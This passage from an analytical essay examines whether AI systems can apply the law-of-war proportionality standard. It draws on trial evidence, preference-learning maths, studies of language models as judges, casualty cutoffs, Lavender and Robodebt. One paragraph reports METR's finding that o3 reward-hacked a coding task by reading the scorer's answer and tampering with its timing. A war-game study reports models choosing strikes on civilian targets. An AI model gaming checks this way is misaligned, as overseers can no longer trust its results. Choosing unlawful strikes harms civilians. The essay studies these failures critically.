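None of them proposed 200 metres. The trial judges acknowledged that they lacked detailed evidence on several of the factors and that the variation was "difficult to delimit precisely". They still considered 200 metres a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, and they used it for all four towns. But the guns were 25 to 27 kilometres from Knin and about 19 from Benkovac, and Konings had testified that errors increase with distance. For Obrovac, the judges made no findings on which weapons the army had used or how far from the town it had fired them.

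The choice of distance had a large effect. Doubling the margin from 200 to 400 metres quadruples the area around each target in which a shell counts as properly aimed, from about 0.13 to 0.50 square kilometres. Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre margin. They also offered other explanations for distant impacts, including faulty ammunition and military targets the court had not identified.

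The prosecutors replied that 200 metres was generous to Gotovina, because it exceeded the errors that Konings and Rajčić had described. They added that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any identified target, which they considered too far to be accidental misses.

In November 2012 the appeals judges agreed unanimously that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre standard. According to the summary that the ICTY read in court, the trial judgment contained no evidence suggesting that margin and no specific reasoning that led to it. A majority then held that no reasonable court could find beyond reasonable doubt that the shelling was unlawful. The majority also reversed the finding of a joint criminal plan to remove the Serb population, which had supported the convictions, according to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*.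 Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented, objecting that the majority had not considered the evidence as a whole. Besides the 200-metre standard, the trial judges had relied on Gotovina's order to shell the towns and on testimony from people who were there.

The unanimous part of the decision concerned how the trial judges had arrived at their number. It did not rule out using distance as evidence, and a margin based on each gun's accuracy, its range and the weather might have been upheld. But some properly aimed shells would land outside even a well-founded margin. If 5 per cent of a gun's shells land outside the margin when the crew aims correctly, a thousand lawful shots will produce about fifty apparent violations, so a share of 4.5 per cent would be no reason for suspicion. If the expected share were 0.1 per cent, 4.5 per cent would be much stronger evidence of unlawful aim, though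 the gunners might still have been aiming at a lawful target the court didn't know about.

The legal question was still whether the gunners had aimed at military targets, and the distance was only a proxy for this. The case also shows how far trained judges can differ, since the trial judges convicted Gotovina and a majority of the appeal judges acquitted him on largely the same evidence.

### Testing a machine without agreed answers

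These disagreements weaken the argument that people should make such decisions because they make them well, but they do not show that machines would do better. Testers would need to know the right answers to show that, and people disagree about the answers in the cases where the comparison would be most interesting.

Agreement with experts is a poor substitute. Suppose software has to decide whether 15 civilian deaths would be acceptable in the attack on the headquarters. Of the ten officers, four would approve the attack and six would reject it, so software that rejects it agrees with 60 per cent of them. If testers pick two of the officers at random, the chance that the two agree is 21 in 45, or about 47 per cent. The developers could truthfully advertise that their software agrees with officers more often than officers agree with each other, even though it has only given the majority's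 answer. Developers who trained the software on the officers' verdicts would face the same difficulty.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* illustrates what testers can do instead. It reports 90 simulated crises in which three language models, all now superseded, chose military actions. The study is not presented as a comparison with objectively correct responses, but it could still count strikes on civilian objects, which the law forbids. Gemini-2.5 did better than LLaMA-3.1 on this measure, choosing an average of 0.90 such strikes per simulation compared with 3.47.

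The study also scored how much civilian harm each model would accept. The average was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. A model could get a lower score by refusing attacks that the law allows, so a lower score is not necessarily more accurate. Across all the models, the average rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 towards the end. The models may have become inconsistent, or they may have been responding to higher stakes as the crisis worsened. The study concludes that choosing between such models also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

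### What the standard still excludes

Defenders of proportionality can reply that a standard may be useful even if people disagree about hard cases. All ten officers would accept two civilian deaths in the attack on the headquarters and reject an attack that they expected to kill a hundred. A court could condemn the second attack without deciding which officer's limit was correct. The real experiment gives this reply some support. Although the academics and officers reached different answers, they did respond to the relevant factors, and the standard seems to have led them to do so.

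Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, thinks people applying the principle should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. Reviewers can often establish whether a commander checked who was in a building or considered a smaller weapon, even if they disagree about how many deaths to accept. But a commander could complete every step carefully and still approve an attack that others consider excessive.

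*In Bello Proportionality*, which shares three authors with the experiment, is more pessimistic. It argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance in real life. It suggests approaching the principle through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who acts.

The protection the standard gives depends on how many attacks fall between the clear cases. If commanders mostly face choices like the one between two deaths and a hundred, the disagreement hardly matters. If they often expect between three and sixty deaths, whether an attack on the headquarters goes ahead may depend on which of the ten officers is on duty. Testers could use the clear cases to reject software that would approve an attack killing a hundred people. But software could pass all of those tests using either the strictest officer's limit or the most permissive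 one's, and the results would not show which it had used.

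## Can a system learn a standard that no one can write down?

To build software that applies the officers' standard, engineers can train a model on the officers' verdicts instead of starting from a limit that one officer has chosen. Christiano and colleagues did much the same with people's preferences for the simulated backflip, and developers now use versions of this method to train chatbots. How well it would work for a legal standard depends on what people's verdicts contain and on what is lost when training turns them into numbers.

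### How verdicts become a score

In preference learning, people see two options and pick the better one. The model gives every option a score, *r*, and the engineers assume that the chance of a person preferring option A to option B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99 per cent.

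Suppose ten officers compare two ways of using Surrender Bot's laser, A and B. Seven say that A causes less needless suffering, and three say B. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If *d* is A's score minus B's, the probability of these answers is proportional to σ(*d*)⁷ × (1 − σ(*d*))³, which is highest when σ(*d*) = 0.7. *d* is therefore ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85.

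Two different groups of officers could have given those answers. In one group, everybody finds the choice difficult and would pick A about seven times in ten. In the other, seven officers are certain that A is better, three are certain that B is, and none would change their mind. The first group might benefit from more information about the injuries, whereas the second seems to disagree about values. But the score gap is 0.85 in both cases. Engineers could tell the groups apart by asking each officer several times or asking how sure they were, but the formula has no way to include that information.

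More of the disagreement disappears when a system acts on the scores. If it always chooses the option with the higher score, it will choose A every time, and would do so even if the officers had split 51 to 49, so the minority has no influence on that choice.

Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's preferences. Suppose three equally large camps of officers rank three possible uses of the laser. The first camp ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the officers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. The best the formula can do is give all three the same score, which looks like indifference even though every officer has a firm ranking.

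Comparisons between attacks also don't show which attacks are excessive. Adding 100 to every attack's score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so a model could rank a thousand attacks perfectly without indicating where the unlawful ones begin. Engineers can fix this by including "hold fire" among the options being compared.

The ten officers' limits for attacking the enemy headquarters were 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 40 and 60 civilian deaths. If the attack would kill ten civilians, six officers would prefer attacking to holding fire, so attacking scores 0.41 higher. If it would kill eleven, only four would prefer attacking, so attacking scores 0.41 lower. A system that learned these verdicts exactly and chose the option with the higher score would attack at ten expected deaths and hold fire at eleven, so it would have a ceiling of ten that nobody wrote down.

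### Checklists and written principles

Comparisons show which option people preferred but not why. Developers who want more control can use a rubric, in which experts list what a good answer should contain and assign points to each item. A person or another AI model then grades the system's answers against the rubric, and training adjusts the system to raise its scores.

Lawyers writing a scoring rubric for software that drafts advice on targets might award two points for estimating how many civilians are nearby and two for considering a smaller weapon, and deduct five for recommending an attack on an unverified target. A grader can check these items fairly easily. The lawyers might also include "weighs the harm properly against the advantage", but the grader would then have to make the judgement that the lawyers could not define. If they left this item out, the software could get full marks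 without weighing the harm against the advantage at all.

The points also act as weights. The five-point penalty for attacking an unverified target outweighs the four points for good practice. If the lawyers later added another two-point item, such as considering a warning, good practice would be worth six points, and the software could earn a positive score for advice that breaks the law. The lawyers could prevent this by making verification a condition for getting any points, which would turn that part of the standard into a rule.

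Written principles leave more to the grader's judgment. Developers describe in ordinary language how the system should behave, and an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the description better. Its choices then replace the officers' choices in the formula. Anthropic calls its version of this method Constitutional AI. The one-line principle that Kundu and colleagues tested is an extreme example.

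If the principle only repeated the treaty's ban on excessive harm, the new system would learn the grading model's interpretation of "excessive", which that model had learned from earlier text and human verdicts. Anyone could read the principle, but they would have to test the system on particular attacks to find out what harm it treats as excessive.

A model may be able to match one person's standard without a checklist. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes how the law professor Eric Posner and a research assistant ran a large contracts exam through ChatGPT some months after he had graded it. They gave the model little guidance, but its grades correlated very highly with his. This is some evidence that a model can pick up an unstated standard, though a correlation mainly shows that the two graders put the students in a similar order.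 If ChatGPT had given every student ten marks fewer than Posner did, the correlation would have been just as high, but more students would have failed. A system that ranked attacks in the same order as a commander could still approve far more of them.

### Asking about facts and asking for a verdict

Engineers also have to decide whether to ask the people who label their examples for a verdict or only for facts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods give different results. An engineer who thinks it safer to ask only for facts might have labellers say whether a man in a picture is carrying a weapon and whether he is close to a fighting position, then have software work out from their answers whether he is a lawful target. The alternative is to ask the labellers directly whether he is a lawful target.

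The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in a block of flats, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts. Twenty online workers looked at each picture or text without seeing the code and said which of the three features it had. The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any feature. Another twenty workers saw the code, said whether the picture or text violated it, and then gave their reasons by selecting the features that were present.

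Answers from workers who were asked only about features produced more violations, even though the two methods should logically give the same result, because a violation just means having one of the features. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of the comments, 37.8 per cent of the meals, and about 63 per cent of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

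One possible explanation is that the workers who saw the code knew more about the situation. An outfit might show a lot of skin for an office but not for a night out. To test this, the researchers told a third group about the setting without showing them the code. On average, this group's answers still differed significantly from the verdicts. Asking for the reasons before the verdict made no significant difference.

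Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to false accusations when asked for a verdict, because a mistaken verdict may harm someone, while a factual mistake only describes the world incorrectly. By the formula for the submarine hunter's cutoff, a worker who thought a false accusation and a missed violation equally bad would find a violation whenever it was more likely than not. One who thought a false accusation twice as bad would do so only when the probability of a violation was above 67 per cent. The researchers also say that judging facts and judging violations may be different mental tasks. Their experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

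They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on new examples. The classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from discarding between 50 and 95 per cent of the training data. For the comments, using a larger text classifier improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, while training the smaller one on the right kind of labels improved it by about 5.5 per cent.

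These classifiers were small compared with today's language models, and the labellers were online workers judging trivial rules. But the difference was already in the human labels before any training, so a more powerful model trained on the factual labels would reproduce them more faithfully, including the excess violations.

The result casts doubt on a common plan for military software, in which sensors establish the facts and a program applies the law. It doesn't show which way such a program would err in war. In the experiment, people gave the benefit of the doubt to whoever might have broken the code. Among officers judging whether a pilot may attack, some might give it to the person on the ground and others to the pilot. Either way, engineers who wanted to reproduce the officers' verdicts would have to ask them whether the pilot may attack, not just what the facts are.

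### Do chatbots share ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable?

A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it on a particular standard, so it may already have picked up ordinary ideas of what is reasonable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested this for the reasonable person of civilian law. Arbel, a law professor, worried that a model might recite the textbooks if he asked it directly, so he repeated three published experiments on ordinary people, with separate sessions of a model as the participants. The sessions shared no memory, so a model could not adjust its answer about one version of a story to fit its answer about another. Arbel also gave the models personas that together roughly matched the US population, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education.

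In the first experiment, the models rated how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution before an accident. Lawyers learn from textbooks to compare the cost of the precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the original study by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, the cost hardly affected people's ratings. Other people's behavior mattered much more, and participants rated the person about 5 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when most others took the precaution. Arbel's twelve models gave 5,595 valid answers and mostly showed the same pattern, but with personas, even the closest model's rating rose by only 2.6 points. The personas brought the models slightly closer to people overall, although the closest model without a persona had a rise of 4.6 points.

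The second experiment concerned a $2.99 charge that was hidden in the small print and contradicted what the company had told the customer. The original participants were 56 lay people and 55 people with legal training from Harvard and Yale. Arbel counted a model as similar to the lay people if its average answer was within one standard deviation of theirs. This test is lenient, because about two-thirds of individual lay people's answers would fall within that range if they followed a bell curve. Most of the twelve models were similar to the lay people on whether a court would enforce the charge, about half on whether it was fair, and only about four on whether the customer had consented to it.

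In the third experiment, a man buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The shop assistant lies to him either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People think the lie about the points matters more to him, but they also think he consented more fully in that case. Most of the nine models Arbel tested did not reproduce this odd combination, and six judged that he had consented less after the lie about the points. Arbel concentrates on the models that performed best and describes the finding as exploratory.

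The original studies were public when developers trained some of these models, so the training data may have included the results. But the models' failures in the third experiment suggest that most of them were not just repeating answers from that data.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to ordinary people than at judging how much it matters. This would be a serious weakness in applying proportionality, where even experts who respond to the right factors disagree about how many deaths a given target justifies. A model that knew only that more deaths are worse and that a more valuable target justifies more of them could not decide difficult cases.

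Arbel's models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, are now several generations old. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put similar questions to 26 models from six developers and to 500 people. The questions asked for numbers in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, how long a police traffic stop should take, and how many weeks the police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the ideal amount. An earlier study by Kevin Tobia, which supplied 13 of the questions, had found that the amount people consider reasonable tends to fall between what they consider average and what they consider ideal.

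Each model answered each question twenty times. The models' answers generally fell within the range of the human answers but were statistically distinguishable from them. They varied less than people's answers and tended to favour the government and corporations more. The models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers were closest to those of participants who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues describe these differences as suggestive and call for more systematic research.

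The method may explain part of the difference in variety, because asking one model twenty times is more like asking one person twenty times than asking twenty people once. The tilt towards the government would matter more in war, since the law of targeting exists to restrain governments. However, none of the 25 questions concerned an attack, and answers that favour letting the police track a car do not show how a model would value civilian lives.

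### Language models as judges

Judges are a more demanding comparison group because they apply legal standards for a living. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not, although it influenced the judges to some extent.

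Posner described further experiments in a lecture in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In one, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges decided inconsistently and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, whereas the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner calls the models formalists, meaning they follow the rules and disregard broader considerations such as fairness. He suggests this may be because models learn from written judgments, which contain the official reasons for a decision but not everything that influenced the judge. He also points out that law students tend to be formalists, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges.

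It isn't clear whether GPT-4o or the judges did better in the war crimes case. GPT-4o followed the law more closely if the defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but if the judges were responding to something that a good judge should consider, the model failed to account for it. Training a model to agree with the judges would teach it to respond to sympathy either way, because the verdicts don't show which influences on the judges were mistakes.

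*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o and two somewhat newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments, which covered about 50,000 decisions, used cases in which following a rule would lead to an unjust result. People tended to balance the rule against justice. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

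Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh harm against advantage, so an all-or-nothing approach would suit it poorly. But Katz and Zamir studied conflicts between the law and something outside it, whereas here the law itself requires the weighing. A model that follows the law rigidly might still do it. Researchers would have to test this directly, and with current models, because developers have replaced all three of these.

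Both studies use human decisions as a comparison without assuming that they are right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) goes further, comparing models with judges on criminal sentences and using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. According to the study, this suggests that models with suitable instructions can sentence more accurately than judges.

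Being closer to the judges' average doesn't by itself make a model more accurate than the judges. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that outputs 7 years differs from it by only 1. If the right sentence is 10 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by 4 on average, so the model is more accurate. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the model is wrong by 5 years and the judges still by 4 on average. The judges might also all be too harsh, in which case a model close to their average would be too harsh as well.

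Averaging gives similar defendants similar sentences, whichever judge they would have faced. That would be fairer even if nobody knew the right sentence, but consistent sentences can still be inaccurate. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the broader claim that language models can make judging more objective by supplying empirical evidence of what legal texts mean.

### From giving verdicts to choosing targets

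In all of these experiments, a model gives an opinion on a case that someone else has written. A military system might also have to propose a series of actions as the situation changes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tests this more directly. In each of its simulations, a single model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and another five were strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or a power station.

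GPT-4o chose an average of 1.50 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, between the averages for Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. These strikes were rare for all three models, given that a simulation had up to 252 actions, but the law allows no such strikes. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. The models differed much less on targets with both civilian and military uses, choosing between about 15 and 17 per simulation, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

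The casualty figures need more caution. The study gave each kind of target a fixed score based on three past attacks, such as 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. A model's average therefore depends on which kinds of target it chose and does not measure how many deaths it would accept for a particular military advantage. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The study also had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether officers playing the same countries would have chosen fewer civilian targets.

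The number of civilian strikes rose towards the end of the simulations, as did the average casualty score. A tester who asked a model on the first turn whether it may bomb a hospital might get the right answer but learn little about what the model would do on the twelfth turn.

### What the goal becomes

Learning from verdicts undermines the stronger version of Schuller's premise, that people must be able to say in advance how to calculate the goal. Training still requires a number, but it can be a measure of how well the model predicts people's verdicts, which anyone with the data can calculate. This trains the system to agree with certain people, and designers still have to decide who those people are and how to combine their verdicts when they disagree.

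The ten officers show how much this second decision matters. Each row of the table uses the same ten limits.

| How the designers combine the verdicts | Most civilian deaths the system would accept |
|---|---|
| Attack only if all ten officers would | 2 |
| Attack if at least eight would | 5 |
| Attack if more than half would | 10 |
| Use the average of the ten limits | 17 |
| Attack if at least one would | 60 |

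The limits in the table range as widely as the officers' own. Training has moved the choice to whoever picks the row, without reducing the disagreement. The legal presumption of civilian status might favour a cautious row for identifying targets, but the law gives much less guidance on weighing harm against advantage. Designers could also include the officers' split in the output and refer attacks to a person when, say, between two and eight officers would approve them. On these figures, the system would refer every attack expected to kill between 4 and 40 civilians. That might be a sensible use of the machine, but people would still have to decide most of the difficult cases.

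The choice of people matters just as much. Suppose the designers decide that the two most permissive officers are unreasonable and remove their verdicts. More than half of the remaining eight would accept five deaths but not six, so the system's limit falls from ten to five. Replacing American officers with Israeli ones could also lower the limit, if the two groups differed as the participants in De Wijze and colleagues' experiment did. Designers can't avoid judging the officers by including every one they can find. The legal test is based on a *reasonable* commander, so they would still be assuming that the typical officer is reasonable.

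Agreement on the training cases may also fail to carry over to new ones. A learned system can, however, consider facts that a formula leaves out. The formula for the fuel depot had no entry for the pumps that supplied water to a camp of displaced people, but a language model could read the radio message about them and take it into account. Arbel's results suggest that the model might well recognise the pumps as a reason against the attack, but could give this reason too much or too little weight. The officers' earlier verdicts would not correct that error if none of the cases had involved water.

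Testing can limit this risk only for familiar kinds of cases. If a system agrees with the officers in all of 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, its designers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would disagree in fewer than 3 cases in 1,000 drawn from the same source. The calculation doesn't apply to kinds of attack missing from that source. People's standards can also change, and Arbel warns that an older model will keep reflecting the norms of the period it learned from. Wagner noted that foreign forces in Afghanistan became more cautious during the war. A model trained on officers' verdicts from the early years could therefore have kept giving verdicts that those officers no longer agreed with.

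## What happens when a number replaces the judgement?

A numerical limit, whether one commander chose it or a model learned it from ten officers, replaces a judgement about excessive harm. The number may match that judgement well while staff only consult it, but much less well once they use it to choose attacks. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tended to break down when governments used them to control the economy.

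### Why the best score disappoints

Suppose software scores every attack that planners could make. Call an attack's true value *V* and the software's error ε, so that the score is *U* = *V* + ε. To keep the mathematics simple, assume that *V* and ε are independent, that both follow bell curves, and that both have a mean of zero, so an average attack counts as zero. The expected true value of an attack that scores *u* is then

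*u* × σV² / (σV² + σε²),

where σV² is the variance of the true values (a measure of how widely they spread) and σε² is the variance of the errors. The fraction is the covariance of *V* and *U* divided by the variance of *U*. Because the errors are independent of the true values, the covariance is just σV², and the variance of the scores is the sum of the two variances.

If the errors and the true values have equal variance, an attack's expected value is half its score, so an attack that scores 10 has an expected value of 5. If the errors have four times the variance of the true values, the expected value falls to 2. The attacks with the highest scores tend to be both valuable and overrated by the software. So although the errors average zero over all the attacks, the scores of the ones the planners pick are too high on average.

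The gap widens as the planners consider more attacks. If *V* and ε each have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of ten attacks will have an average score of about 2.2 and an average value of about 1.1. For a thousand attacks, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The planners still gain by searching more, but the score overstates the chosen attack's value by about 2.3 instead of 1.1. If they know the variances, they can correct for this by halving every score. This would not change the ranking, but it could change the decision when they compare an attack's value with the civilian deaths it would cause.

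Errors that follow a bell curve are a mild case, because very large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that an error adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the score of one attack in a thousand, perhaps because someone entered the wrong coordinates. Planners who choose among ten attacks have about a 1 per cent chance of meeting such an error. Planners who choose among ten thousand are almost certain to meet several, and they will pick the attack with the largest error. On average, that attack will be worth no more than one picked at random. A wider search therefore makes the result worse, although the software is as accurate as before.

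The problem can be worse if the system pursuing the score can also affect how it is calculated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, to write a fast version of a piece of code. A scoring program worked out the correct answer in advance, then checked the code's answer against it and timed the code. The model's code searched the scoring program for the correct answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing. This satisfied the measure without doing any of the work METR wanted. When METR asked about such solutions, the model could recognise that the user had not intended them, so explaining the task better might not have prevented them.

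### From Vietnam to the casualty cutoff

Armed forces managed wars by numbers long before they had AI. Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that AI decision-support systems extend this habit of translating legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistics. Dorsey gives a fuller history in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026).

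During the Vietnam War, the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure its progress in bringing the countryside under control. The system tracked indicators such as enemy presence and government control in each hamlet. The indicators looked precise, but they depended on subjective reports, and people manipulated the data. Critics later named the underlying mistake the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the war. People commit it when they concentrate on what they can measure and treat everything else as if it didn't matter.

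The military also began to use the term "collateral damage" in this period and to estimate it before attacks. The estimates dealt mainly with infrastructure at first and later with civilian deaths. Late in the century, the doctrine of network-centric warfare called for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could act faster. After 2001, American analysts reportedly used data on people's movements and contacts to choose targets for "signature strikes", in which the attackers did not know the targets' identities. Planners also had a program nicknamed Bugsplat for estimating civilian harm. According to Dorsey, such models often leave out secondary explosions and the later effects of damage to services.

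*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* traces part of this development outside the armed forces. It argues that cost-benefit analysis was combined with digital data processing in American law, spread to American warfare, and then affected how people interpret IHL.

Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, or NCV, which is the highest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept without asking a superior. If the NCV is five, the commander can approve an attack expected to kill three civilians but must refer one expected to kill seven. Some NCVs have been zero, so any expected civilian death required senior approval. In the campaign against Islamic State, the values varied with the type of target and the density of the surrounding area. Dorsey says the United States introduced NCVs in 2011, but she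 also mentions reports of a threshold of thirty during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the practice seems to be older than the formal policy.

The cutoff was meant to determine who decides on an attack. Dorsey cites the military law scholar Geoffrey Corn, who says it was never meant to determine how much harm the law allows. As with any fixed limit, an attack can be unlawful below the cutoff or lawful above it.

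Dorsey thinks the number can still replace the legal judgement. One reason is anchoring, which means that people tend to stay close to the first figure they see. A commander who knows that the cutoff is twenty may start to think of fifteen deaths as moderate, although the cutoff contains no information about the target. Another reason is that a cutoff may lead staff to neglect precautions. On her reading, the law requires attackers to take every feasible precaution first, and proportionality is a final safeguard for harm they still cannot avoid. Staff who start from the cutoff may stop once the estimate is low enough, even if a smaller bomb or an attack at night would have killed nobody. She also fears that, because estimates and approvals from one round of attacks influence the next, a level of harm that commanders accepted as exceptional can gradually become normal.

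The formula for disappointing scores implies another problem, even if everyone understands the cutoff. Suppose that attacks of a certain kind kill ten civilians on average, and that half the variation in the staff's raw estimates comes from real differences between attacks and half from error. If the estimate for one attack is four deaths, the best forecast is seven, halfway between the estimate and the average. Yet under a cutoff of five, the commander could approve this attack without asking anyone. Staff could avoid the problem by adjusting each estimate toward the average before reporting it. Otherwise, the cutoff will tend to let through attacks whose harm they have underestimated.

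A cutoff can also protect civilians. When it is zero, a junior officer under pressure can't approve even one expected death, however persuasive the case seems at the time. Dorsey reports that the Pentagon had dropped NCVs from its doctrine by 2018, apparently because they were ineffective, though few details are public. She thinks they still influence how allied forces operate.

### Lavender

The best-known recent accounts of such limits come from Gaza. On 3 April 2024, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, Israeli sister publications (Fortune, 2024), reported that the Israeli military had been using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people to kill. The Guardian had the sources' accounts before publication and ran its own article, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), the same day.

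According to the Guardian, six Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters that the Lavender system had played a central role in the war. Four of them said that at one point it had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The investigation described limits much like NCVs. According to a copy in the AI Incident Database, two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative Lavender had marked. It had previously allowed none when it assassinated low-ranking militants. The sources also said the army had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. Dawn quotes a source who said the officers knew a strike on the commander of the Shuja'iya battalion would kill over 100 civilians. Dorsey quotes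 another source from the investigation, who said officers could bomb low-level targets when they expected twenty civilian deaths, "even without special permission".

One source in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. That is hardly enough time to find out whether a man is a fighter. At that speed, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names on the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The report does not claim that the army approved attacks on everyone listed, and other staff may have estimated the civilian harm separately.

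The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected much of this in a written reply to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces could attack. It said that its directives require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and that commanders assess the expected advantage and collateral damage for each target individually. It also said that it does not attack when the expected damage would be excessive. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

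The disagreement may be partly about what the software does and partly about how people used it. A later report in the NZ Herald described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that uses a percentage score, which is hard to reconcile with descriptions of it as a simple database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the military's systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out.

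The reply does not directly address the figures of 15, 20 and 100. An army could assess every attack individually and still set limits for categories of target, so a limit alone would not prove the rest of the sources' account. If that account is accurate, though, the limit depended mainly on the target's rank. The same limit would have applied to a junior operative asleep at home and to one about to launch a rocket, although the military advantage of killing them could be very different. The number would then have replaced the assessment of military advantage that the proportionality rule requires.

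On these accounts, Lavender listed potential targets, while people in the army set the allowance for civilian deaths and decided to raise it from zero to 15 or 20. The software supplied so many names that officers could apply that decision thousands of times, with little chance to notice when it did not fit a particular case.

### An averaged income

Civilian officials have much more time than a targeting staff, and the people affected by their decisions can usually appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a number can replace a judgement even under these conditions, and without machine learning.

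From 2015, the Australian government used the scheme to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The law based many benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office's income figures could cover a whole year, so the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, and the person did not supply payslips or similar evidence, the government could claim a debt.

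An invented example with simplified rates illustrates the effect. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn up to $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no income for the other 13 fortnights of the year, and correctly receives $500 in each, so she owes nothing.

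Her income for the year was $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

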